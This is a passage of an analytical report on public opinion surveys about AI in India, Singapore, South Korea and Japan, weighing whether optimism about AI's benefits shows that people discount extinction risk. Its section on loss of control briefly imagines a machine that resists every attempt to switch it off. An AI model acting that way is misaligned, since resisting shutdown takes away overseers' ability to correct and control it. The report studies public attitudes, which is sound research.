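Suppose the people outside the sample are 30 points less excited than those inside it in both countries. If they make up 80% of adults in India and 20% in Singapore, the survey overstates national excitement by 24 points in India and 6 points in Singapore. Correcting for this would lower Singapore's 2026 figure from 61% excited to 55%. These shares are assumptions, but the comparison holds as long as most Singaporeans resemble the people on the panel.

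The age limits exclude people over 74, whose views probably differ from those of the young, as older Singaporeans' answers on jobs did in Pew's survey. But fewer than one adult in ten is over 74, so including them would move most results by only a point or two. The sample may also miss foreign workers, who are a larger group. About three in ten people living in Singapore are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and Ipsos does not mention them in its description of its method. Few of the builders and domestic helpers among them are likely to have joined a survey panel.

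In Singapore, national samples have so far given results similar to those of Ipsos' panel. In 2026, excitement barely led nervousness in Ipsos' survey and did not clearly lead concern in Pew's. In Pew's telephone survey of 2019–20, 72% of Singaporeans called AI good for society, and in each year since 2023, between 64% and 73% of Ipsos' respondents there have seen more benefits than drawbacks in AI. If the panel consisted largely of enthusiasts, its answers ought to be more positive than those of the telephone sample, but they are not.

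Jobs may be the exception. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 39% of Singaporeans expected AI to make the job market better and 30% expected it to make it worse. A year later, 46% told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs. The Ipsos panel may be more hopeful than Singaporeans as a whole, perhaps because educated people expect to keep their jobs. But Ipsos asked about the next three to five years and Pew about the next 20, and the same person could easily expect AI to improve the job market at first and reduce the number of jobs later.

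Sample size is probably the bigger problem in Singapore. Ipsos says a 500-person sample is accurate to within plus or minus five points in any one year, so even the latest fall in excitement could be due to chance. To halve that margin, Ipsos would need to interview four times as many people, or about 2,000, as it did in Japan in 2025.

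## Questions about catastrophe and extinction asked in the four countries

In October 2023, the polling company Deltapoll asked people in Japan, South Korea and Singapore about extinction from AI, which the surveys discussed so far had not done. The survey, which a British government body commissioned ahead of the first AI safety summit, did not cover India.

### Extinction as a global priority

For the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, Deltapoll interviewed over 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries, including 1,142 in South Korea, 1,137 in Japan and 1,134 in Singapore, and weighted the answers to match each country's adult population. The survey asked how far they agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The question echoed the statement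 that AI researchers and executives had signed in May 2023.

Agreement was highest in South Korea, at 56%, and lowest in Germany, at 40%. The published summary gives no figures for Japan and Singapore, but both must lie between these two. Their exact shares are in the accompanying data tables. No more than 13% of people disagreed in any country.

In South Korea, more than four people agreed for every one who disagreed. The ratio was at least three to one in Japan and Singapore. In all three countries, at least 31% took neither side or gave no opinion.

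This is the closest any of these polls comes to testing whether people discount extinction risk. Someone who discounted the risk could easily have disagreed with the statement, and at most 13% of respondents did. Others who discounted it may have chosen a middle answer. But even if everyone who did not agree discounted the risk, that would be 44% of South Koreans and at most 60% of Japanese and Singaporeans. The real shares must be lower, because some of those people had no opinion.

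In the same survey, the largest group of respondents in each of South Korea, Singapore and Italy thought that AI has more benefits than risks. In Germany, the largest group thought it has more risks than benefits, yet Germans were the least likely to call extinction a global priority.

Japan was among the countries where the largest group of respondents saw more risks than benefits in AI. This result was less favourable than the one Ipsos had found a few months earlier with its statement about AI products.

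### How much the agreement tells us

The 56% agreement with the extinction statement is weaker evidence of fear than it appears, because the wording presupposes that a risk of extinction exists and respondents judge only how much it matters. A respondent who had never thought of AI as dangerous could learn from the question that it might kill everyone, and then agree out of caution. The figure therefore does not measure how many South Koreans expect AI to cause extinction, or how many had thought about it before the interview.

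The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may also have raised agreement. Most respondents had lived through Covid lockdowns two or three years earlier, and few people would want to say preventing such disasters is unimportant.

Acquiescence may have raised agreement too. If a share $a$ of respondents agree with everything and the rest answer truthfully, and the published share who agree is $A$, the share of truthful respondents who agree is

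$$t=\frac{A-a}{1-a}.$$

If one in five South Korean respondents agreed with everything, the share of truthful respondents who agreed, $t$, would be $(0.56-0.2)/0.8 = 45\%$, and at most $0.13/0.8 \approx 16\%$ of truthful respondents would have disagreed. This would weaken the result, but truthful respondents who agreed would still outnumber those who disagreed by nearly three to one.

The government's summary also omits the words "from AI", which the original statement uses when it refers to the risk of extinction. If Deltapoll left them out of its questionnaire too, some respondents could have been thinking of extinction from any cause. That is unlikely in a survey about AI safety, and the omission is probably an abbreviation.

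People may endorse the priority without supporting any particular action. Deltapoll asked separately about two policies. Most people in every country supported having independent experts test powerful AI for safety, with support ranging from 59% in Japan to 76% in Singapore and Britain. Most also supported a government-backed institute to do such testing, and support was again lowest in Japan, at 51%.

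Japanese respondents' lower support may partly reflect a tendency to agree less with survey statements generally. This tendency could also have lowered their agreement with the extinction statement, so a gap of a few points between Japan and South Korea would not show that the Japanese worry less about extinction.

### Loss of control and biological weapons

Deltapoll also asked how worried people were about AI being used for cyberattacks, AI helping to design biological weapons, and humans losing control of AI. In nearly all of the nine countries, more than half of respondents were worried about these risks. The summary does not list the exceptions, which could include one of the three Asian countries.

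Two of these questions, on biological weapons and loss of control, concern ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Many researchers who warn of extinction expect loss of control to cause it. However, the word "worried" does not show how likely people thought these events were or how many deaths they had in mind. Someone worried about losing control of AI might be picturing a stock market crash set off by trading software, or a machine that resists every attempt to switch it off.

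Even so, the answers are far more relevant than those to Ipsos' question about whether AI products make people nervous. People can be relaxed about a translation app and worried about a pathogen designed with AI, but pollsters will learn of that worry only if they ask about it.

### A rogue AI within a year

In its yearly predictions survey, Ipsos has asked people in all four countries how likely they think it is that AI will go out of control in the coming year. According to the World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023), an average of 27% across 34 countries thought it likely that a rogue AI program would cause problems around the world in 2023. The average had barely changed from the year before, and the share was significantly higher in India, Indonesia and China.

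India's high share suggests that people in countries optimistic about AI can still worry about losing control of it. But Ipsos' Indian respondents are better off and more urban than the country as a whole, so the result is weak evidence of what most Indians think.

For its *Predictions 2025 Report* (2024), Ipsos interviewed 23,721 adults online in 33 countries, including all four discussed here, between 25 October and 8 November 2024. On average, 35% expected significant disruption from a rogue AI, the same as a year earlier. The average had risen by about eight points between the predictions for 2023 and those for 2024, around the time Ipsos found a jump in nervousness about AI products. The list of countries changed, and perhaps the wording did too, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

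People were more likely to expect other disasters in 2025 than rogue AI. Globally, 49% thought a nuclear conflict was likely and 47% expected a pandemic caused by a new virus. Ipsos called the unchanged figure for rogue AI surprising because a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had disabled computers around the world in 2024. That outage did not involve an AI escaping control, but since Ipsos thought it relevant, some respondents may also have been thinking of computer failures.

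The one-year limit makes the question a poor measure of fear of extinction. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, provided it has not already done so. She would reasonably call a catastrophe unlikely next year. But over 20 years, she would put the chance at

$$1-(1-0.02)^{20}\approx 33\%.$$

A person with that belief is very worried, yet Ipsos would count her among the majority who do not expect a rogue AI.

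In the 2024 survey, 65% on average expected AI to eliminate many jobs in their country, nearly twice the share who expected disruption from a rogue AI. A year later, in Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025), the share expecting job losses ranged from 76% in Singapore and Indonesia to 46% in Japan. It had risen by nine points in Singapore, seven in Japan and three in both South Korea and India.

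### Autonomous weapons

In a survey on world affairs published in November 2023, Ipsos (2023) measured how many people saw AI-enabled autonomous weapons, "such as drones and robots", as a threat. The table gives the shares for the four countries and some Western ones.

| Country | See autonomous weapons as a threat |
|---|---|
| Germany | 73% |
| Singapore | 73% |
| United States | 70% |
| South Korea | 67% |
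| Great Britain | 66% |
| Japan | 60% |
| Sweden | 60% |
| India | 54% |
| Average of 30 countries | 69% |

Singapore and South Korea were close to the Western countries. India had the lowest share of the 30 countries, although a year earlier it had been among those most likely to expect trouble from a rogue AI. Indians may see armed drones as protection against Pakistan and China, and people are unlikely to see a rogue program that way. This explanation is untested, but the difference between India's two results shows that a single question about danger can't establish how fearful a country is.

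The question also doesn't directly measure concern about extinction. A swarm of drones that chooses its own targets could kill thousands of people in a war without threatening humanity's survival. People may therefore fear such weapons but find extinction far-fetched, or fear extinction mainly for other reasons.

### Broader questions about threats, mainly in India

Several other surveys have asked people in India about AI as a threat, though none of them names extinction from AI.

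The oldest survey is from 2017 and was done for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that studies threats to humanity. CleanTechnica's *Global Attitudes To Climate Change Risks Show Increasing Concern* (2017) reports that the polling company ComRes interviewed more than 8,000 people in eight countries, including India, Germany, Britain and the United States. The survey asked about risks that might affect 10% of the world's population, then about 750 million people. This definition of a catastrophe is more precise than any in the later surveys.

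According to The Quint, an Indian news site, 84% of respondents considered climate change a global catastrophic risk, and people ranked it as a bigger threat than epidemics, weapons of mass destruction or AI. Neither report gives a figure for AI, in India or elsewhere. The low ranking is unsurprising, since the survey took place five years before ChatGPT was released. Respondents may still have thought AI was a serious danger, because a person can call several things catastrophic risks and rank one of them last.

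In August 2024, a survey for The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, covered 2,106 people in India, as well as people in Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the United States. The Elders' *Existential threats* reports that 60% across the five countries saw AI as a significant threat, compared with 71% for pandemics and 76% for climate change. It gives no separate figure for India on this question. Despite the report's title, the survey asked only whether AI was a "significant" threat, not an existential one. Respondents' main worries seem to have been more ordinary, since 81% feared job losses from automation and 80% feared cyberattacks.

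In the survey, 29% of respondents also said they knew little or nothing about AI's risks. They are the most likely to give an answer about a threat they have never considered.

Under the heading of climate action, The Elders' summary misleadingly says that "56% of South Koreans believe AI is a global priority". This is almost certainly Deltapoll's result with the words about extinction left out. A reader would think most South Koreans want their country to invest in AI, but the respondents had agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority.

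A survey by the research company Forrester allows a comparison between India and Singapore. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* reports that 45% of respondents in Indian metropolitan areas thought AI posed a serious threat to society, compared with 36% in Australia and 28% in Singapore. Indians appear to be the most worried of the three, but they were also the most aware of AI. In the Indian cities, 95% had heard of it, compared with 81% in Singapore and 65% in Australia. If the shares who saw a threat are out of all respondents and only people who had heard of AI could see one, the shares among those people were

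$$\frac{45}{95}\approx 47\%,\qquad \frac{28}{81}\approx 35\%,\qquad \frac{36}{65}\approx 55\%$$

for India, Singapore and Australia. On that reading, Australians who know about AI are more worried about it than their Indian counterparts, and Singaporeans are the least worried either way. A "threat to society" could mean fake videos or unemployment, so these figures are not estimates of how many people fear a catastrophe.

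In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a survey by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, Singapore and India but not South Korea. Asked about the next five years, slightly more than a third of respondents named the development of AI as a leading worry, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. The report does not break this share down by country. Respondents could also have opposite reasons for worrying about AI development, since some might fear that their country is falling behind and others that the technology is advancing too fast.

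The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2026* contains an index of how seriously people take various risks, based on samples of about 1,000 people in each G7 country and in Brazil, India, China and South Africa. It covers Japan and India but not South Korea or Singapore. The index gives equal weight to five questions about each risk. Even when such an index includes AI, two countries could have the same score for different reasons, so the answers to the individual questions would be more useful for studying fear of a catastrophe.

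### How close each question comes

The table orders these questions roughly by how directly they bear on extinction risk.

| Survey and date | Which of the four countries | Subject of the question | Main weakness as a measure of extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deltapoll, October 2023 | Japan, South Korea, Singapore | Reducing the risk of extinction as a global priority | No estimate of likelihood |
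| Deltapoll, October 2023 | Japan, South Korea, Singapore | Worry about loss of control and biological weapons | No scale of harm |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2017 | India | Risks that might affect a tenth of humanity | Far short of extinction, and long before ChatGPT |
| Ipsos, October–November 2024 | All four | Disruption from a rogue AI | One-year limit and no clear scale of harm |
| Ipsos, November 2023 | All four | Threat from autonomous weapons | A single military use |
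| The Elders, August 2024 | India | AI as a significant threat | No particular danger |
| Forrester, after ChatGPT's release | India and Singapore | AI as a serious threat to society | No particular danger |
| Public First, reported June 2026 | Japan, Singapore, India | AI development as a top concern | Possibly includes fear of falling behind |

Only the first row concerns extinction, and it includes no Indian respondents. The question about a tenth of humanity is the only one that quantifies the harm, but it is too old to show what people think now. All the surveys with known dates came before the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

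### The question that is missing

A more direct question would be whether people believe AI could cause extinction. Roy Morgan (2025), an Australian polling company, asked 1,413 Australians by text message in October 2025 whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". Of those polled, 25% said yes, up from 20% two years earlier, and 75% said no.

The 75% of Australians who answered "no" to Roy Morgan were not necessarily dismissing the risk. Deltapoll never found more than 13% disagreeing with the extinction statement, and although Australia was not in its survey, a difference this large probably owes more to the questions than to the countries. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely within 20 years could answer "no" to Roy Morgan and still agree with Deltapoll's statement, because they think even a small risk deserves attention. Roy Morgan's results also have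 no "don't know" category, so the 75% must include people who had never considered the matter, unless they declined to take part.

No known poll in Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India has asked a yes-or-no question of this kind or asked people to estimate the probability of extinction. No poll in India appears to have asked directly about extinction.

Pollsters rarely ask about extinction anywhere. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* collects 1,785 poll questions about AI from 50 countries. Its three groups of questions on extinction or catastrophe contain 21 questions, and its group on superintelligence and loss of control contains 12, while its group on general feelings about AI contains 161. Some questions about extinction may be outside these groups.

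The averages in that collection also depend on the type of question. Agreement averages 62% for concern about superintelligence and loss of control, 49% for concern about extinction or catastrophe, and 28% for perceptions of extinction risk. The countries and years differ between the groups, so the comparison is rough. It fits the gap between Deltapoll's results and Roy Morgan's, since people seem more willing to call extinction a concern than to say they believe it could happen.

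Surveys in India may have asked about catastrophe or extinction even though no such question is known. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes the Global South as "starkly underrepresented" in surveys of attitudes to AI. The review concentrates on North America and Europe and urges caution in applying its findings elsewhere. Polls published only in Hindi, Tamil, Japanese or Korean are also easy to miss for anyone who works mainly in English.

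National pollsters such as Lokniti-CSDS in India, NHK in Japan, Gallup Korea and Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies may well have asked about extinction. Psychologists may have too, since the ATAI scale, one of their standard questionnaires, includes the statement that AI will destroy humankind. A national sample's answers to that statement would be more direct evidence than Deltapoll's results, though psychologists often test such scales on students or volunteers. Another possible source is the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, which survey people around the world about AI.

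International academic surveys often focus on subjects other than catastrophe and extinction. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence (GPO-AI)* (2024), a University of Toronto project covering 21 countries, focused on topics such as job losses, deepfakes and state regulation.

Gallup is asking about awareness of AI, use of it and attitudes towards it in more than 140 countries for its 2026 World Poll, in partnership with Microsoft. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho write that there are no standardised global data yet on how people think about AI. This overlooks the question Gallup itself asked for the World Risk Poll. Lau and Nugroho also explain that a question people understand easily in one country may confuse people in another, because awareness of AI varies so much. A question about extinction would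 face this problem more in India than in the other three countries. To be useful there, it would need a short explanation that an interviewer could read aloud, a clear "don't know" option, and an earlier question on whether the respondent had ever heard that AI might threaten humanity.

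## Whether optimism about benefits shows that people discount extinction risk

Pollsters have hardly ever asked people in the four countries about extinction, so the claim that these publics discount it rests mostly on an inference from their optimism. Step by step, the inference is:

1. Most people say that AI excites them, or that its benefits exceed its drawbacks.
2. People who expect benefits expect little harm.
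3. People who expect little harm think extinction is unlikely.
4. People who think extinction is unlikely have considered it and dismissed it.

The online panels in India, South Korea and Singapore support the starting point, but the Japanese panel supports it only weakly. Any of the other three statements could be false even if the starting point is true.

### Expecting benefits and expecting harm

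In the 2026 Ipsos survey, the shares of people who were excited and who were nervous add up to more than 100%, so some people must have been both. The table shows the smallest possible overlap and the overlap we would expect if the two feelings were independent.

| Country | Both excited and nervous (minimum) | Share of excited people who were also nervous (minimum) | Both, if the feelings were unrelated |
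|---|---|---|---|
| India | 42% | 53% | 50% |
| Singapore | 19% | 31% | 35% |
| South Korea | 14% | 19% | 30% |
| Japan | 0% | 0% | 15% |

More than half of the excited Indian respondents must also have been nervous. The zero for Japan means only that the two shares were too low to guarantee that any respondents were both.

Two other surveys found a similar mixture in South Korea. In *Public Perception of AI* (2024), South Koreans were among the most worried about losing their jobs to AI, and well above average in seeing it as a tool for solving problems. The global averages were 48% and 68%, so at least 16% of South Korean respondents must have held both views. Daum News' *Six out of 10 Koreans believe AI brings more benefits than risks* covers a mid-2024 science ministry survey of 765 people, in which 18.5% named malfunctions and technical errors as a potential risk and 18.3% named malicious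 use.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measures the perceived benefits and risks of AI on separate scales because the two "need not be opposite ends of a single scale". The risk scale includes a statement that unchecked AI could pose existential threats to humanity. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study in nine countries, including China and Taiwan but none of the four discussed here. People who saw more risk in AI were more willing to accept its military uses, contrary to what the researchers expected, perhaps because some people think their own army needs a dangerous technology.

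### Expecting little harm and thinking extinction unlikely

In India, 80% of Ipsos' respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. The share who were worried about extinction is unknown, and the 80% figure places no limit on it, because a person can hold both views. If half of the respondents were worried, for example, between 30% and 50% of all respondents would hold both.

Ipsos' figures put an upper limit on the share of people worried about extinction only if nobody who sees a net benefit is worried. Under that assumption, at most 20% of Ipsos' respondents in India could be worried, 32% in Singapore, 33% in South Korea and 50% in Japan. Polls from South Korea allow a rough test of the assumption. In mid-2023, 66% of Ipsos' respondents there saw more benefits than drawbacks. A few months later, 56% of Deltapoll's respondents there agreed that reducing the risk of extinction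 should be a global priority. If the two panels were alike, at least 22% of people held both views. People who agree with Deltapoll's statement may not be afraid, but they probably don't think the risk is unimportant.

People can take catastrophe seriously and still answer "mostly help" in the World Risk Poll or agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. An Indian respondent who gave AI a 5% chance of killing everyone in India might well agree that the products' benefits are greater, and on most answer scales would call a catastrophe unlikely, even though a 5% chance amounts to about 70 million expected deaths.

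Whether the pharmacist is discounting the risk depends on what "unlikely" means. If it means anything below 50%, many of the researchers who warn about extinction are discounting it too, because they put the chance at 10% or less. Her estimate isn't unusual. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) cites an earlier survey in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. A poll that offered only "likely" and "unlikely" would group her with the people who said 1%.

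### American polls from 2023

Pollsters in the United States have asked the same people about both AI's benefits and the risk of extinction. Their results help show how the two attitudes are related, though they can't show what people in Asia think.

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, polled 2,444 adults online and adjusted the results to match the population. It found that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. It also found that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. Only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. A poll that asked only for the most likely cause would therefore have missed most of the people who thought extinction from AI was a real possibility.

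In the sample, 31% expected AI to do more harm than good, but only 9% thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. At least 22% therefore expected net harm without thinking extinction that likely, so much of the pessimism about AI must have concerned other harms. Optimism about AI may also have had little to do with extinction.

Rethink Priorities also found that 72% of people worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. In its statistical model, expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted daily worry more strongly than believing in extinction risk did. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to imagine losing a job than the end of humanity, even if they believe both could happen. People who worry little about AI from day to day may therefore still think extinction is possible.

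The polling company YouGov tested whether the design of its survey had raised concern about extinction. In early April 2023 it surveyed 20,810 American adults, of whom 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. They had first answered questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about an open letter warning of "profound risks". YouGov then surveyed another 1,000 people, moving the letter question to later, listing eight other possible causes of extinction and letting people say that AI could not possibly cause it, which 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned.

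The result held after the rewording, but it doesn't show that Americans had thought hard about extinction. 43% were concerned about humanity ending from any cause, while 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone in the second group should also be in the first, so many people must have formed their answers as they read each question. Rethink Priorities adds that "concerned" could mean that people think the outcome is likely, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it.

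Answers about benefits were much less stable. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. About two months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, while Rethink Priorities offered more gradations of good and harm. These differences probably explain much of the 39-point gap, so it would be unwise to infer beliefs about extinction from answers about benefits.

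### Newer American results

The 2023 figure of 48% who saw more good than harm in AI is out of date. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) found that in May 2026, 35% agreed that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks and 37% disagreed.

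Concern about extinction is close to its level of three years ago. YouGov (2025) found that it rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June, while the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 40% to 47%. By spring 2026, 45% were concerned about extinction, according to YouGov (2026), and the share expecting positive effects had risen from 26% to 31%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

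YouGov's 2026 tables break down both answers by group. The table below combines the strong and mild answers, so the last three columns in some rows total slightly more or less than 100%.

| Group | Expect AI to affect society positively | Concerned about extinction from AI | Not concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 31% | 45% | 38% | 18% |
| College graduates | 42% | 43% | 48% | 10% |
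| Without a degree | 25% | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| Family income over $100,000 | 44% | 43% | 46% | 11% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 24% | 49% | 32% | 20% |
| Men | 39% | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| Women | 23% | 46% | 35% | 20% |

College graduates were 17 points more optimistic than other Americans, but about as likely to be concerned about extinction. If no optimistic graduate had been concerned, about three-quarters of the other graduates, a group that includes those who were neutral or unsure about AI's effects, would have had to be. That is possible but unlikely, so some graduates were probably both optimistic and concerned.

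The table also contains some evidence that, in the United States, the more optimistic groups include more people who have rejected the risk. Graduates were much more likely than other people to say they were not concerned (48% against 32%), mainly because fewer of them were unsure. Nobody has tested whether educated Indians follow the same pattern, but if they do, the online panels would make India look more dismissive of extinction risk than it is.

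Optimism about AI and concern about extinction coexist more clearly among people who use AI often. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In 2025, 51% of weekly users expected AI to have positive effects on society, nearly twice the national share. Frequent users may be worried partly because they are younger, since adults under 30 were also twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to be concerned in 2023.

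### Risks that people do not mention

Few people name AI when asked an open question about extinction risks. Elsey and Moss asked about 1,450 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and 9% mentioned AI. In an earlier YouGov poll that gave people a list to choose from, about 17% picked it. The YouGov figure was higher even though respondents chose only about two causes each, which should have lowered it.

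Elsey and Moss tentatively suggest that people may find extinction from AI plausible but not think of it unprompted, or may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly. In neither case would they be discounting the risk. This is also a reason not to read much into Asian publics' silence about extinction, since almost none of the surveys there listed it.

The share of people who name AI unprompted as an extinction risk can change quickly. Otto, of the Existential Risk Observatory, reports that 7% of Americans named AI among their top three causes of extinction in December 2022, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest of four surveys. Each survey had only 300 participants, and Otto calls the method rough. But the rise is far too large to be due to chance alone, and it suggests that many Americans had not connected AI with extinction before.

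People may also believe in the danger without treating it as a priority. In an American poll of 3,008 registered voters reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely without ranking AI that highly, only about 2% did both. So AI was a top issue for about

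$$\frac{2}{27}\approx 7\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{6-2}{73}\approx 5\%$$

of those who did and did not think extinction likely. Allowing for rounding, there may be no difference at all. If Americans who expect extinction are hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority, low priority in Japan or Singapore is poor evidence that people there have rejected the risk.

Warnings about extinction don't seem to make people worry less about ordinary harms either. The University of Zurich describes research by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in which people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained alert to its present harms. People who worry about ordinary harms may therefore also have absorbed the warnings about extinction.

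### Do optimists worry less?

Optimism about AI's benefits would be useful evidence that people discount extinction risk if those who expect more benefits also tend to see less danger. Psychologists have found that pattern for many technologies. People seem to judge a technology partly by whether they like it, so those who like it rate its benefits high and its risks low.

There is some evidence that people who are optimistic about AI's benefits discount its risks. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that perceived risk and benefit were inversely correlated among both experts and the public. It also accepts that one person may see a powerful system as both highly beneficial and highly risky. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of many countries, found that general belief in the benefits of science was the clearest predictor of favourable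 views of AI. Someone who trusts science in general might well assume that scientists will keep AI under control.

Even a fairly strong negative correlation would leave many worried optimists. Suppose that both attitudes follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $\rho$. Among people who are more optimistic than the median person, the share who are also more worried than the median person is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

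If optimism about AI's benefits and worry about extinction are jointly normally distributed and uncorrelated, half of the people with above-median optimism also have above-median worry. With a correlation of −0.5, one third still do. A poll showing high optimism would, given that negative correlation, be a reason to expect somewhat less worry, but only weak evidence of how worried any particular optimist is.

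A correlation of about that size exists in Chinese and German data, but it was calculated across topics rather than people. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), 60 people in China and 52 in Germany rated the risks and benefits of a long list of things that AI might do within ten years. The correlations between risk and benefit were about −0.5 in China and −0.3 in Germany, so the things people found riskiest tended to be those they found least useful. This doesn't show that optimistic people were less worried. Chinese participants also gave some topics, such as AI that supervises people's behaviour in public, positive scores for both risk and benefit.

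The evidence from the four countries themselves is thinner. *Public perceptions of AI's risks and benefits* describes a survey of 1,377 people in Japan in December 2023. Those who knew more about AI expected more benefits, but they were neither more nor less concerned. This suggests that Japanese people don't simply exchange concern for optimism as they learn more. But it says surprisingly little about whether optimists worry less. If knowledge has a correlation of $r$ with expected benefits and none with concern, the correlation $c$ between benefits and concern has to satisfy

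$$r^2+c^2\le 1.$$

If $r$ were 0.3, $c$ could be between about −0.95 and 0.95. In the same survey, 75% of respondents did not know the meaning of any of seven terms such as "generative AI" and "deep learning", so few can have had firm views on how such systems might cause human extinction.

The KPMG study included all four countries and found that concern about risks was only weakly related to trust in AI, but its list of risks left out extinction. No published study appears to have measured how expected benefits and the perceived chance of extinction are related among individuals in any of these countries.

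### Why low priority still matters

Someone in government might reply that it makes little difference whether people have dismissed extinction or never thought about it, because either way they aren't demanding action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They write that officials and interest groups largely decide policy on issues that rank low among the public's concerns. They want the public to press for stronger rules, so they conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction.

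Their own research supports the claim about priority. In a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They also tested messages on 1,063 people, and the messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggest that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike those in their own lives.

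If people do push the idea of extinction away, some of them have heard of the risk without weighing it, which is different from discounting it. A man in Osaka might read a headline about extinction, feel uncomfortable and turn the page. To a politician counting votes, he would look the same as someone who had studied the arguments and rejected them.

People who have never considered extinction might change their minds quickly after a serious accident, while those who have considered and rejected it would probably need more convincing. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares AI with abortion in the United States, where he says polls did not show how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

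### Evidence that would show real discounting

People discount extinction risk when they have heard the argument that AI could cause extinction but judge that outcome unlikely or unimportant. No poll in the four countries has measured what share of the public has heard the argument, or what share of those people discount the risk.

People who told Pew in 2025 that they had heard nothing at all about AI can't have discounted the risk of extinction from it, so at most 65% of Indians, 79% of South Koreans and 89% of Japanese can have done so. The true shares must be much lower, because many people who have heard of AI have never come across the argument that it could cause extinction, and some who have come across it take it seriously.

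To measure discounting, a poll would need to do more than ask whether people had heard the argument for extinction risk. Ideally, interviewers would ask those who had heard it to describe it in their own words. They would then ask for a numerical estimate of the chance of extinction over a stated period and, separately, how much governments should do about it. They would also ask the same people what benefits they expect, and the pollster would publish how the answers overlap.

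Embarrassment could still distort the answers. Rethink Priorities tried to detect it by asking people to guess what percentage of others thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said they thought so themselves. People might have been hiding their own views, or they might have overestimated how many others thought so.

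An experiment would help to show whether people who give low estimates of extinction risk have considered and rejected it or are unfamiliar with the arguments. Researchers could give a random half of a national sample in Japan the main arguments for and against the risk, then ask everyone to estimate it. If most people in both halves put the chance well below 1% and thought it needed no action, and those who had already heard the arguments gave much the same answers, that would be good evidence of discounting. If estimates were much higher among people who had just read the arguments, the other half's low estimates would mostly reflect unfamiliarity.
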